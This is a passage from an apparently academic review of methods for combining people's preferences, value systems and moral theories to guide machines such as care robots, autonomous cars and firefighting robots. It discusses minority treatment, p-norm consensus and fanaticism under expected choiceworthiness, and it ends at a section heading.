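The averaging step can also settle a dispute between voting rules before any rule applies. If the eleven voters all have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for their three places, the totals are 14 for b and 12 for a, and b wins, as under the Borda count. Suppose instead that the three voters with the ranking b, c, a have utilities of 2, 1 and 0.8, so that they object less to a. The total for a rises to 14.4 and a wins, although no one's ranking has changed. The outcome depends on how strong one person's preference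 is compared with another's, a comparison Arrow refused to make. Averaging may be a good way to make it, but the designers then need to defend adding up people's utilities. They can't rely on the merits of Kemeny's rule or the Borda count, because averaging has already fixed the winner before either rule applies.

The reported accuracy is the best evidence that the averaging does little harm in practice. With two options, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote, so the summary matched the majority of the modelled voters in 98.2 per cent of cases. This is reassuring about typical dilemmas, but it does not show how the method treats a group whose views differ sharply from everyone else's.

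### What averaging does to minorities

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse this question in a deliberately simple model. The population has two groups, a majority and a minority whose share α is below one half, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Each person's list of weights is an arrow of length 1, so the average depends only on the arrows' directions and the group sizes. If the options vary equally in all directions, the groups disagree more often the wider the angle between their arrows, from never at 0° to always at 180°.

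When everyone is truthful, the minority's share of victories in disputed cases is the angle between the averaged arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 30 per cent, this formula gives:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
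| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population. The more its values differ from the majority's, the more disputes it has and the smaller the share it wins.

Averaging still treats this minority better than a majority vote on each case would, since the minority would then lose every dispute. This is a further sign that the averaged model doesn't reproduce a vote. Any rule that follows majorities would always side with the larger group if applied to people's actual preferences, but when applied to the averaged model it sides with the smaller group in up to 28 per cent of the disputes in the table.

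Feffer and colleagues say that the problem remains when views vary within groups, although their proofs cover only groups whose members share the same views. The fixed length of the arrows is another simplification, because lengths can differ in the system of Noothigattu and colleagues. A minority whose answers fit the model unusually well could therefore have more influence than its size alone would give it.

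### Strategic answers

The minority's position gets worse if people can misstate their preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that aligns the average exactly with the majority's true preferences. If a 30 per cent minority reports preferences at 90° to the majority's, the majority does this by shifting its report about 25° from its true preferences, away from the minority's.

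They then look for equilibria, which are pairs of reports such that neither group could do better by changing its own. One exists exactly when the angle between the groups is less than 180° minus the angle whose sine is α/(1 − α). This limit is about 155° for a 30 per cent minority and about 125° for a 45 per cent minority. In every equilibrium, the majority wins all the disputes. Beyond the limit, one group or the other always has a reason to change its report.

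This analysis assumes that people can report their weights directly and know how large the groups are. Visitors to Moral Machine only answered questions, and they had little to gain by lying because the site was meant for studying human judgement. They would have more to gain if manufacturers announced that the answers would determine how real cars behave. Fioravanti and colleagues raise the same worry about their own results but leave strategic behaviour to future work. They note that very few rules resist it on unrestricted rankings, and hope that permutation processes will allow new rules that do.

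Feffer and colleagues consider two replacements for the average. One takes the median of each weight separately. No individual can gain by lying, but in their model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The other, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. It also gives nobody a reason to lie, and a minority of 30 per cent wins 30 per cent of disputes on average. Its critics think it leaves too much to chance for important decisions. If each car made a new draw for each accident, two cars in identical situations could sacrifice different people solely because of the draw.

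Proportional influence isn't always the right aim either. If a minority believes that doctors' lives matter more than cleaners' lives, it's hard to see why that belief should decide 30 per cent of disputed accidents. But 30 per cent may be far too little for a minority of wheelchair users who object that the majority's weights put them at greater risk. Every rule discussed here would treat these two minorities alike if they were the same size and their weights were at the same angle to the majority's. Feffer and colleagues recommend discussion among the people affected as well as voting, which at least gives each group a chance to state its reasons.

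## Combining many people's value systems

A ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. Suppose a patient's son and daughter both rank Remind first, the son because it leaves the decision to the patient and the daughter because it keeps the patient's data private. The hospital then buys a dispenser that sends out no data but sounds an alarm until the patient takes the medicine. The daughter may welcome it and the son may object. The designers could not have predicted this disagreement from the rankings, but they could have if they knew each person's value system, meaning the weight the person gives to each value and how they think actions serve it.

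A combined value system can therefore guide a machine in cases that nobody has ranked, and people can read it and object to it. The voting system for cars also extrapolates to new cases, but it relies on weights for features such as the victims' age, which predict choices without explaining them. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives another reason to combine value systems, based on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. In Paris in 2023, 137,622 people voted, about 6.5 per cent of residents, and low turnout tends to favour the wealthy. A city could correct for this if it knew all its residents' values, but it would have to learn the values of people who don't vote.

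Combining values can also give a different result from combining choices. The nurse, the relative and the patient each cared about only one value, and their vote was a three-way tie. Their weights on health, autonomy and privacy are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Averaging these gives each value a weight of one third, which leads the robot to monitor.

### The nearest consensus

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, proposed a general method for combining value systems, and Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, extended it. A value system in the later version has four parts:

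1. A set of values.
2. A set of actions or policies.
3. An interpretation, which gives a number for how far each action promotes or demotes each value.
4. Preferences among the values, either as a ranking or as a number from 0 to 1 for each pair, where 0.5 means indifference.

Everyone shares the first two parts, but interpretations differ. For example, people can agree that respect matters at a funeral but disagree about whether black or white clothes show it.

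The method looks for the value system closest to everyone's, first for the interpretations and then for the preferences. If Tᵢ(j) is person i's number for entry j, T(j) is the consensus number and wᵢ is person i's influence, the consensus minimises

U = [Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ |Tᵢ(j) − T(j)|ᵖ]^(1/p)

For any finite p, each entry is a separate problem. Suppose three people with equal influence give the numbers 0, 0 and 1. The consensus x then minimises 2xᵖ + (1 − x)ᵖ:

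- If p = 1, this is 1 + x, which is smallest at x = 0, the median.
- If p = 2, the answer is 1/3, the mean.
- For any p above 1, x = 1/(1 + 2^(1/(p − 1))). This is 0.41 at p = 3 and 0.48 at p = 10, and it approaches 1/2 as p grows.

A large exponent p moves the result here to the midpoint between the lowest and highest numbers, whereas in a power mean it moves the result towards the highest number.

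### Whether the egalitarian setting is egalitarian

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and the limit of large p egalitarian. They connect the egalitarian label to Rawls because the limit minimises the largest disagreement between any member and the consensus. But Rawls was concerned with people who have the least, and the limit gives extra influence to people with the most unusual answers, whether they are rich or poor. A poor person with typical values gets no extra influence. If 999 people answer 0 and one answers 1, the limit gives a consensus of 0.5, so that one person counts for as much as everyone else together. Even p = 10 gives 0.32.

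The label is easier to defend if distance from the consensus measures how badly a person will fare under decisions based on it. The person with the largest distance then has the strongest complaint. Distance may measure this for wheelchair users whose safety the majority undervalues, but not for everyone with unusual values. The formula also depends only on the largest single disagreement, so someone who differs from the consensus by 0.5 on ten questions counts as better off than someone who differs by 0.6 on one.

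The utilitarian label has a similar weakness, because setting p to 1 maximises total welfare only if each person's welfare falls in proportion to the distance between their own view and the result. If it falls with the square of the distance, the mean maximises the total instead. The terms aren't settled either. In a master's thesis, Abia Alonso (2025) calls the mean egalitarian and the midpoint fair.

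### Energy policy in a Dutch municipality

The first case study uses a Participatory Value Evaluation, a kind of online consultation, which the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held in 2020. Participants divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices in writing. Analysts found five common values in the explanations: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

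Siebert and colleagues had developed a way to estimate each participant's value system from these answers. It records a 1 if the person links a value to a policy and a 0 if not, and it uses the written explanations to correct inconsistencies. A value's importance is the total number of points the person gave to the policies linked to it. This produced 795 value systems, which Lera-Leri and colleagues combined with equal influence. The consensus positions of the values, where 1 is the top of the ranking, were:

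| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 to 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 to 3.00 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The order of the values is the same from p = 2 to p = 10, but at the egalitarian extreme they all tie.

The exponent matters more for the links between values and policies. At p = 2, each entry is the share of participants who made the link. The highest is 45 per cent, for the link between leadership and the policy in which the municipality takes charge. Because no link was made by a majority, every entry is 0 at p = 1, which means that no policy serves any value. At the other extreme, every entry is 0.5, because at least one person made each link and at least one did not. The municipality couldn't use either of these last two matrices to choose a policy.

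The p = 2 matrix is more useful. If all five values count equally, municipal leadership has the highest column total (0.79), followed by residents acting for themselves (0.78) and large-scale generation in a few places (0.52). Participants' own points give the same top three in the same order. This confirms the ranking only weakly, because the estimates came partly from those points.

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to compare the average disagreement with the largest one. Moving from p = 1 to the egalitarian extreme cut the largest disagreement about a value's position from 3 places to 2 and raised the average by 8 per cent. For the links, it cut the largest disagreement from 1 to 0.5 but raised the average from about 0.09 (judging by the p = 2 figures) to 0.5. The researchers also find the exponent p whose consensus is equally far from both extremes, which is about 3 in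 the Dutch data. Decision-makers can use it to see which extreme a given p is closer to, but not to decide which extreme to prefer.

### Religion and permissiveness in 34 countries

The second case study treats 34 countries as the members of a society and uses data from the European Values Study, a large survey. It considers two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two actions, divorce and parenthood by same-sex couples. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its citizens who say that religion is important in their lives, from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. The country's interpretation of religiosity is based on religious citizens' opinions of the two actions, and its interpretation of permissiveness is based on other citizens' opinions.

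Lera-Leri and colleagues stop at the consensus value system. The last column below shows a further calculation, the average of the two values' judgements of same-sex parenthood, weighted by the consensus preference. A positive number means approval.

| p | Preference for religiosity, equal influence | Preference for religiosity, influence by population | Verdict on same-sex parenthood, influence by population |
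|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | −0.07 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.12 |

When countries are weighted by population, the preferred value changes between p = 2 and p = 3, but the verdict on same-sex parents changes earlier. A machine using this consensus would approve of same-sex parents at p = 1 and disapprove at p = 2, while it would approve of divorce under all four settings. At the egalitarian extreme, population has no effect, and 0.58 is the midpoint between the values for Czechia and Georgia. The other 32 countries could change their answers within that range without affecting the result.

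Some of the published figures are also not uniquely determined. Religiosity scores above 0.5 in 17 of the 34 countries. With equal influence and p = 1, every number from 0.48 (Lithuania) to 0.51 (Russia) is equally close overall to the countries' answers, so the slight preference for religiosity could just as well have been one for permissiveness.

The egalitarian extreme allows an even wider range of solutions. The countries disagree most about same-sex parenthood under permissiveness, where their judgements range from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland, so no consensus can bring the largest disagreement in the interpretations below 0.775. Any other entry can take any value that keeps its own disagreements within that limit. The judgement of divorce under permissiveness, for example, can be anywhere from −0.015 to 0.325. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave it as 0.234 in 2022 and 0.159 in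 2024, and both are correct solutions. Taking the midpoint of each entry's range would remove the ambiguity.

Lera-Leri and colleagues present the study as an illustration rather than a finding about European values, and the data support that caution. In Azerbaijan, same-sex parenthood scores slightly worse under permissiveness (−0.85) than under religiosity (−0.83). The permissiveness score reflects what non-religious Azerbaijanis think, which is not the same as what a commitment to permissiveness would imply.

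### Combining meanings and priorities separately

Abia Alonso objects that the method combines interpretations and preferences independently, although they are closely related. His example is security, which some people think guns protect and others think guns threaten. Suppose one person gives security a weight of 0.9 and judges that carrying a gun harms it (−1), while another gives it a weight of 0.1 and judges that carrying a gun promotes it (+1). Each gives the remaining weight to one other value, which both think carrying a gun mildly serves (+0.2). Their overall verdicts are −0.88 and +0.28, which average −0.30. If the designers average the weights and the judgements separately, security has a weight of 0.5 and a judgement of 0, and the verdict is +0.10. This verdict favours carrying guns because separate averaging doesn't account for the person who cares most about security being the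 one who thinks guns harm it.

One proposal is that everyone should share one interpretation of each value, with "private security" and "collective security" as separate values if necessary. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* similarly builds individual value systems on a grounding, which measures how well each option serves each value. People differ only in their weights, which add up to 1. These measurements must also be in the same units for everyone, because a weight depends on the units of what it multiplies, as *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

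Abia Alonso then compares two ways to find the consensus weights. Value-oriented aggregation picks the weights closest to people's weights. Action-oriented aggregation picks the weights that produce evaluations of the available actions closest to people's evaluations. When p = 2, the average weights satisfy both, because averaging the weights also averages the evaluations.

At p = 1 the two methods can give very different results. For the nurse, the relative and the patient, every possible set of weights has the same total distance from theirs, so the value-oriented method doesn't single one out. The action-oriented method looks for weights that match each option's median score among the three people, which is 0.8 for Monitor, 0.4 for Call and 0.55 for Remind. Weights of 0.14 on health, 0.84 on autonomy and 0.02 on privacy reproduce these scores exactly. But each of the three people cares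 about a different value, so their value systems give no reason to favour autonomy. Its large weight comes from the particular options on the list and would be a poor guide to a new option. Value systems were attractive because they could handle unforeseen cases, and the action-oriented method loses some of that ability.

### The missing study of formal properties

Abia Alonso and colleagues complain that the distance method was developed without any study of its ethical properties or the uses it suits. The complaint is partly fair, since the 2022 paper left these properties to future work and the 2024 paper mostly cites earlier results about the same family of distance functions.

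For finite p above 1, if everyone gives the same number, the consensus is that number, and raising one person's number never lowers it. Each entry therefore comes from an idempotent aggregation operator. But the entries may be inconsistent with one another. If three people's rankings of the values form a Condorcet cycle, with every pairwise preference 0 or 1, the consensus at p = 2 can place health above autonomy, autonomy above privacy and privacy above health, with each of these entries equal to 2/3. The same cycle appears at every finite p, because an entry exceeds 0.5 exactly when a majority has that preference. This problem could not arise in the European study, which had only two values. Combining positions in a ranking, as in the Dutch study, avoids it.

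Abia Alonso and colleagues classify possible methods along four dimensions:

- **Judgement structure:** People may have personal interpretations of a value or share one. Averaging personal interpretations works when they differ slightly, but opposed ones need reconciling first.
- **Ethical paradigm:** A low exponent suits a population with similar values, and a high one suits decisions that need to protect minorities, such as whether to replace stairs with ramps.
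- **Generality:** A general method is cheap and ready to use. A tailored one costs more but can serve a specific aim, such as making decisions from the consensus as similar as possible to those each person's values would lead to. They call this aim minimal decision divergence.
- **Deliberation:** People can discuss their values instead of, or before, having a formula combine them. Discussion may produce agreement on what a value means, but it is slow and open to groupthink and polarisation.

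At p = 10, one dissenter can move the consensus of a thousand people almost a third of the way across the scale. Their guidelines therefore understate the risk of bias by listing exponents between the two extremes as having none.

### Letting people choose the exponent or refuse the consensus

Choosing an aggregation method is itself a value judgement that can favour some stakeholders over others, as *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) observes. In *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, Trevorrow and Ajmeri propose letting the people affected determine the exponent, p. Each person states how strongly they prefer utilitarianism to egalitarianism. The program combines these preferences, converts the result into a single value of p and uses it to combine the value systems.

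The program then needs another exponent to combine people's preferences about exponents. Trevorrow and Ajmeri try a range of exponents and average the results, which is also a choice by the designers. They also acknowledge the difficulty that someone may favour utilitarianism because their own values are in the majority. Using data from the European Social Survey and invented preferences about principles, they report that their method gives fairer and more representative results than rival methods when people's principles reflect their personal values. It also does better when the measure of success includes people's preferences about principles, but this is largely to be expected because the rival methods don't use those preferences.

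*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single consensus with several agreements. Each person states a value system and how far they are willing to move from it. A program links people with similar systems, then gradually moves each person's system towards those of the people they are linked to and back towards their original one. It adds or removes links depending on whether the changes stay within people's limits. Each resulting group has its own agreement, and nobody has to accept one outside their limits.

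The formula also makes the interpretation of a value depend on how much weight each person gives it. If a person gives a value the weight w, moving its interpretation a distance d from theirs carries a penalty of (d/(1 − w))². People who care more about a value therefore have more say over what it means. Someone with a weight of 0.9 counts 25 times as much as someone with a weight of 0.5.

On the same Dutch and European data, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that individuals do substantially better than under existing methods. Some of this gain is automatic, since a smaller group's agreement can always fit its members more closely, and an agreement for one person fits perfectly. Separate agreements suit a machine that can treat people differently, such as a care robot that follows one policy for patients who value privacy and another for those who don't. A municipality has to adopt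 one energy policy for everyone, so it would still need to combine the groups' agreements.

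## Combining moral theories when it is uncertain which is right

The designers of the care robot could know every fact about the patient, and everyone's wishes, and still not know whether the patient's good or the patient's consent should decide what the robot does. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use the title term for uncertainty about moral or evaluative matters, as opposed to descriptive ones. In one of their examples, Alice can spend £20 on either a pleasant meal out or four bed nets that protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows this, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

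MacAskill and colleagues describe a morally uncertain person by a list of options, a list of moral theories and a credence in each theory. Each theory evaluates the options by their choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing them. An option is appropriate if a rational and morally conscientious agent with those credences would not prefer any other option to it. An appropriate option can still be wrong according to the true theory.

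### Expected choiceworthiness

If the theories' scores are comparable, the default rule of MacAskill and colleagues is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(a) = c₁t₁(a) + c₂t₂(a) + … + cₙtₙ(a)

Here cᵢ is the credence in theory i and tᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a according to that theory. The credences add up to 1, so the rule is a weighted mean with theories in place of criteria. It treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. A doctor who is 90 per cent sure that a drug is harmless won't prescribe it for a mild headache if there is a 10 per cent chance that it will kill the patient.

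Suppose the care robot's designers have a credence of 0.6 in a utilitarian theory and 0.4 in a theory of rights, under which monitoring or calling without consent wrongs the patient. The scores are invented.

| Option | Utilitarian theory | Rights theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Monitor | 8 | −4 | 3.2 |
| Remind | 5 | 0 | 3.0 |

The robot monitors the patient, although neither theory ranks monitoring first. Monitoring is a reasonable hedge because it does nearly as much good as calling and is a much less serious wrong.

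### The exchange rate between theories

This result assumes that one point of wrong in the rights theory matters as much as one point of good in the utilitarian theory. If the designers multiply the rights scores by r, the robot calls the doctor when r is below 0.375, monitors when r is between 0.375 and 1.125, and reminds the patient when r is higher. The designers could ask a patient how much privacy a gain in health is worth, but they can't set r in a similar way, because a utilitarian doesn't think that violating a right is bad in itself and so doesn't weigh it against good outcomes.

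MacAskill and colleagues respond by matching the rule to the information each theory provides. If each theory has an interval scale but the theories share no unit, designers can use variance normalisation, which divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation so that every theory's scores are equally spread out. If a theory only ranks the options, a version of the Borda count can score each option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The designers can then normalise these scores in the same way and weight them by their credence in the theory.

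| What the designers assume | Call | Monitor | Remind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both theories share a scale | 1.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Both have scales, but no common unit | 1.96 | 2.02 | 1.46 |
| The rights theory only ranks | 2.43 | 2.34 | 1.95 |
| Both theories only rank (Borda scores) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The robot monitors in the first two cases and calls the doctor in the last two. Under the rights theory, calling is a much greater wrong than monitoring, but a ranking does not show how much greater.

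Equal spread is also a doubtful aim when one theory implies higher stakes than another. Two utilitarian theories might differ only over whether animals count. They already share a unit, human suffering, so there is no good reason to normalise them, which would shrink the stakes of the theory that includes animals. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, proposes that how we compare and combine theories should depend on their content, including the deeper claims that explain their evaluations. This suits theories with a common core, but the robot's designers would still have to find one between utility and rights.

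### Why build uncertainty into a machine?

Kyle Bogosian argued in 2017 that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, summarise two of his reasons. Moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and when opinion is widely divided, a machine built on any single theory is probably built on a wrong one.

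The second reason is a strong argument against confidence in one theory. In a survey of philosophers that Takeshita and colleagues cite, 32 per cent favoured consequentialism, 31 per cent deontology (the view that duties can bind whatever the consequences) and 37 per cent virtue ethics. If credences matched these figures, any one theory would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong. It doesn't follow that a mixture is right, and monitoring may be wrong on every theory the designers take seriously. The case for a mixture has to be that hedging avoids the gravest wrongs. The first reason is weaker, because people who can't agree on a theory may not agree on credences and exchange rates either.

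Credences could come from surveys of philosophers or from the public. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) uses a statistical model to sort a society's moral views into a few classes, each with its own preferences. Such figures measure support, and a widely held theory can be false. A designer who uses them as probabilities that a theory is correct needs to explain why popularity is evidence of moral truth, or else acknowledge that the method is a weighted vote.

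### An implementation with three models

Takeshita and colleagues built what they describe as the first implementation of the idea to be evaluated by experiment. They trained a language model, DeBERTa-v3, separately on three parts of ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements from paid online workers:

- The utilitarian model produces a number for the well-being in a described situation, which serves directly as the score.
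- The deontological model estimates the probability that an action is permissible for a human being.
- The virtue model picks the most fitting of 695 words for character traits, and the score is how positive or negative that word is in a sentiment dictionary.

To combine the outputs, the program merges any theories that share a scale, gives Borda scores to theories that only rank options, divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, and adds them up, weighted by the credence given to each theory. Takeshita and colleagues gave the three theories equal credence. They then tested the models on short items from another part of ETHICS, which records commonsense judgements and was not used to train any of the models.

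| Model | Agreement with commonsense judgements |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% |
| Deontological | 71.5% |
| Utilitarian | 76.5% |
| Virtue | 77.1% |
| Combined | 82.3% |

The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence about moral uncertainty, because combining classifiers that make different mistakes usually raises accuracy whatever they represent. If the three models' errors were independent, a plain majority vote would be right 84.5 per cent of the time. To attribute the improvement to the method itself, the researchers would have to compare it with such a vote, or with three models trained on the same theory.

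In a second experiment, three doctoral students in philosophy were able to judge 16 of 20 pairs of actions. The combined program matched their judgements on 14 of these, and Delphi, a model trained on commonsense morality, matched 13. A difference of one pair is no evidence that either is better. The experiment also may not have tested the size of the scores. Bogosian wanted to normalise over a broad, representative set of actions, so that a particular choice could be important or trivial under a given theory. Takeshita and colleagues found such a set hard to select and instead normalised over the options being compared. With only two options, the standard deviation is half the difference between their scores, so after normalisation the higher score always exceeds the lower by 2, however far apart they were before. If the three models have equal credence, the program therefore chooses the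 option that at least two of them score higher.

All three students thought that neither program would help an expert in ethics as an adviser, and only one thought that the combined program would help other people more than Delphi would. The main complaint was that the programs gave no reasons.

Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that the tests were small and included no dilemmas. They also note that the workers who made the utilitarian data rated the well-being of the person described, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. They want theories in the program partly because common sense may be mistaken, but they judge the program by its agreement with common sense, which can't show whether it has corrected any mistakes.

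### When an unlikely theory decides

Suppose a theory with credence 0.99 gives an act a score of +1, another with credence 0.01 gives it −1,000, and both give 0 to doing nothing. The act's expected choiceworthiness is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01

The rule forbids the act, although the designers are almost certain that it is mildly good. One can defend this verdict as prudent, since a 1 per cent chance of a grave wrong may well outweigh a small benefit. But the rule sets no limit on the size of the scores. If a theory gave the act a score of −1,000,000, a credence of one in a million in that theory would be enough to forbid it.

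Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. A collapsed person lies in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, but there is only a 50 per cent chance they are home. Under the utilitarian theory, which has credence 0.99, left scores −1 and right scores −2. Under the deontological theory, which has credence 0.01, saving a person in visible danger is close to an absolute duty, so left scores −10,000 and right scores −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right, even though the theory with 0.99 credence favours left.

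Szabo and colleagues define the worry formally. A group of theories is dominant if the combined ranking of the options matches the group's own ranking and differs from the ranking that the remaining theories would produce. A method is k-fanatical if, for any starting set of theories and options, one can add a group of theories with a total credence of at most k that is dominant. A method that is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 0.5 is called Pascalian, after Pascal's argument that one should believe in God for even a small chance of infinite reward.

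They prove that expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian by constructing a dominant theory:

1. Take any theories and options, and let s be the largest expected choiceworthiness of any option, ignoring minus signs.
2. Put the options in any order that ends with one that the existing theories do not rank first.
3. Add a theory with credence k that gives the option in position i a score of i(2s + 1)/k.
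4. Multiplying by the credence cancels k, so the new theory adds i(2s + 1) to that option's total and separates any two options by at least 2s + 1.
5. The other theories can separate two options by at most 2s, so the new theory's order always prevails.

The proof works only if scores have no upper limit. If every theory's scores lay between 0 and 1, a theory with credence k could change the gap between two options by at most k.

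Variance normalisation sets a similar limit. In the opening example, the standard deviations over the two options are 0.5 and 500, so the act's scores become +2 and −2. Its expected score is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 2 = 1.96, and the machine may act. But adding a useless option can reverse the result, as it can under min-max normalisation. If a third option scores −1,000 on the first theory and 0 on the second, the act's advantage on the first theory shrinks from 2 to about 0.002, while its disadvantage on the second is about 2.12. The disadvantage is still larger after weighting by credence, so the machine does nothing. Normalising over a fixed set of actions prevents this, provided that the designers can justify the set.

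Szabo and colleagues reject normalisation for a different reason. They assume the theories already share a scale, so a large number reflects a large moral claim, such as international law's prohibition of torture whatever the consequences. Their remedies change the aggregation operator instead of the scores.

### Trimmed means and medians

Statisticians often protect an average from extreme values by discarding them. For each option, the trimmed mean of Szabo and colleagues removes the lowest-scoring theories, up to a total credence of k, does the same for the highest-scoring theories, and takes the weighted sum of the rest. The weighted median discards the most, leaving only the score with at most half the credence above it and at most half below, or the average of two scores if both qualify. In the opening example, the act's median score is +1, which is above 0, so the machine may act.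 Trimming with k at 0.1 also permits the act, and under both rules the firefighting robot goes to the left-hand room.

Szabo and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean is not fanatical for credences up to k but is for any higher credence below 0.5, and that the median is not fanatical at all. These results promise less than they seem to. A method counts as fanatical only if added theories can dominate every possible starting point, so one counterexample is enough to clear it. The counterexample for the median starts with a single theory, which keeps more than half the credence whatever the others are. An unlikely theory can still decide when the likelier ones are split:

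| Theory | Credence | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.495 | 100 | 5 |
| B | 0.495 | −10 | −5 |
| C | 0.01 | −1 | 1 |

Adding C changes the two options' medians from 45 and 0 to −1 and 1, so the second option wins instead of the first. C's scores don't have to be extreme to change the result, because they lie in the middle.

More seriously, the trimmed mean can select an option that every theory scores lower than another. Suppose three theories have credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and k is 0.2. They give one option scores of 24, 20 and 4, and another 18, 19 and 3. The rule removes the first theory's 24 because it is the top score for the first option, which leaves a total of 9.6. It keeps that theory's 18 because it lies between the other two scores for the second option, so the second option wins with 12.4. Dividing by the remaining credence raises 9.6 only to 12,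 which is still too low. The rule should instead cut exactly 0.2 of the credence from each end, splitting a theory's credence where necessary. The averages of what remains are then about 14.7 and 13.3, in the right order.

### The price of ignoring extremes

If one theory has more than half the credence, the median is always that theory's score. Suppose the designers of a farm machine have a credence of 0.4 in the view that the suffering of hens matters about as much as that of people, and 0.6 in the view that it hardly matters. A cheaper process scores +1 on the second view and −1,000 on the first. Its expected choiceworthiness is −399.4, but its median is +1, so the machine uses it. It would still do so if the score on the first view were −1,000,000. Most people would not accept a 40 per cent chance of committing an atrocity to save a little money.

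The median does take account of unlikely physical catastrophes, provided that the designers separate questions of fact from questions of value. If an act has a 1 per cent chance of killing thousands of people, each theory's score includes that risk, and taking the median doesn't remove it. The median can still ignore an outcome that is a catastrophe only according to less likely theories. A designer might also mistakenly enter a factual dispute, such as whether a chemical is toxic, as a dispute between theories. The median would then disregard any danger that seemed less than 50 per cent likely.

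Szabo and colleagues accept that a less fanatical method is less sensitive to stakes, and suggest trimming moderately. How much to trim depends partly on what a credence is. They read it mainly as a share of public support, so a theory that 1 per cent of people hold should not control everyone's robot. If a credence is instead the probability that a theory is correct, this democratic objection no longer applies, and the question becomes how cautious to be about small chances of serious wrong. Maximin over the theories' scores is too cautious on either reading. It ignores credences, and Szabo and colleagues prove that it is also Pascalian.

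### Credences that change with the option

Two of the same researchers later proposed adjusting the credences to the situation. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) places the firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a blockaded country, with scarce insulin in the left-hand room and an unconscious patient in the right-hand one. The robot can't reliably predict whether the blockade will last, so its utilitarian estimate for the insulin is unreliable. They therefore multiply the utilitarian credence by 0.1 for the left-hand room only. If the utilitarian credence starts at 0.6 and the other theory's at 0.4, the first falls to 0.06, and rescaling gives about 0.13 and 0.87. The credences for the right-hand room don't change.

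If the credences in moral theories are adjusted separately for each option, expected choiceworthiness can rank an option first even though every theory prefers another, which violates the weak Pareto principle. For example, one theory might score left at 1 and right at 0, while a second scores them at 4 and 3. If the credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for left but 0.13 and 0.87 for right, then right ranks first, with an expected score of 2.61 against 2.2 for left.

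Szabo and Modgil defend this as a version of Simpson's paradox. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people. But those overall rates describe real groups of applicants, which the robot's two totals do not, since left is evaluated mostly under a theory with low scores and right mostly under one with high scores.

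When a prediction is unreliable, it is better to change the prediction. If the blockade may end soon, the insulin is worth less under utilitarianism, so its score should fall. The probability that utilitarianism is true hasn't changed, so the same credences can apply to both rooms. An option that every theory prefers after this correction will always win.

### Whether theories should be mixed at all

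Dyoub and Lisi (2024), in *Towards Ethical Risk Assessment of Symbiotic AI Systems with Fuzzy Rules*, reject the whole approach. They argue that the main moral theories are incompatible, because nobody can consistently believe both that consequences alone make an act right and that an act can be right regardless of its consequences. They add that these theories are meant to explain what makes acts right or wrong, not to serve as procedures for making decisions. They propose that designers instead identify a system's risks of harm.

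A decision-maker can hedge between incompatible moral theories. Similarly, a doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has may choose a treatment that is safe for both, without believing that the patient has both. Expected choiceworthiness combines the theories' evaluations under uncertainty, which doesn't require the theories to be jointly true. Each theory doesn't have to be a decision procedure either, because the weighted mean is the procedure and the theories only supply its inputs.

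The objection does have force against the inputs. If a theory treats rights as side constraints, giving a violation a score of −12, or even −10,000, replaces that theory with a milder one. Borda scores don't require inventing a number for how wrong the violation is, but they still let other theories outvote the one that forbids it. Assessing risks of harm raises the same difficulty. Dyoub and Lisi list violations of autonomy, privacy and fairness among the harms, so a designer must still decide how serious each is compared with an injury.

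### Arguing between theories instead of adding them

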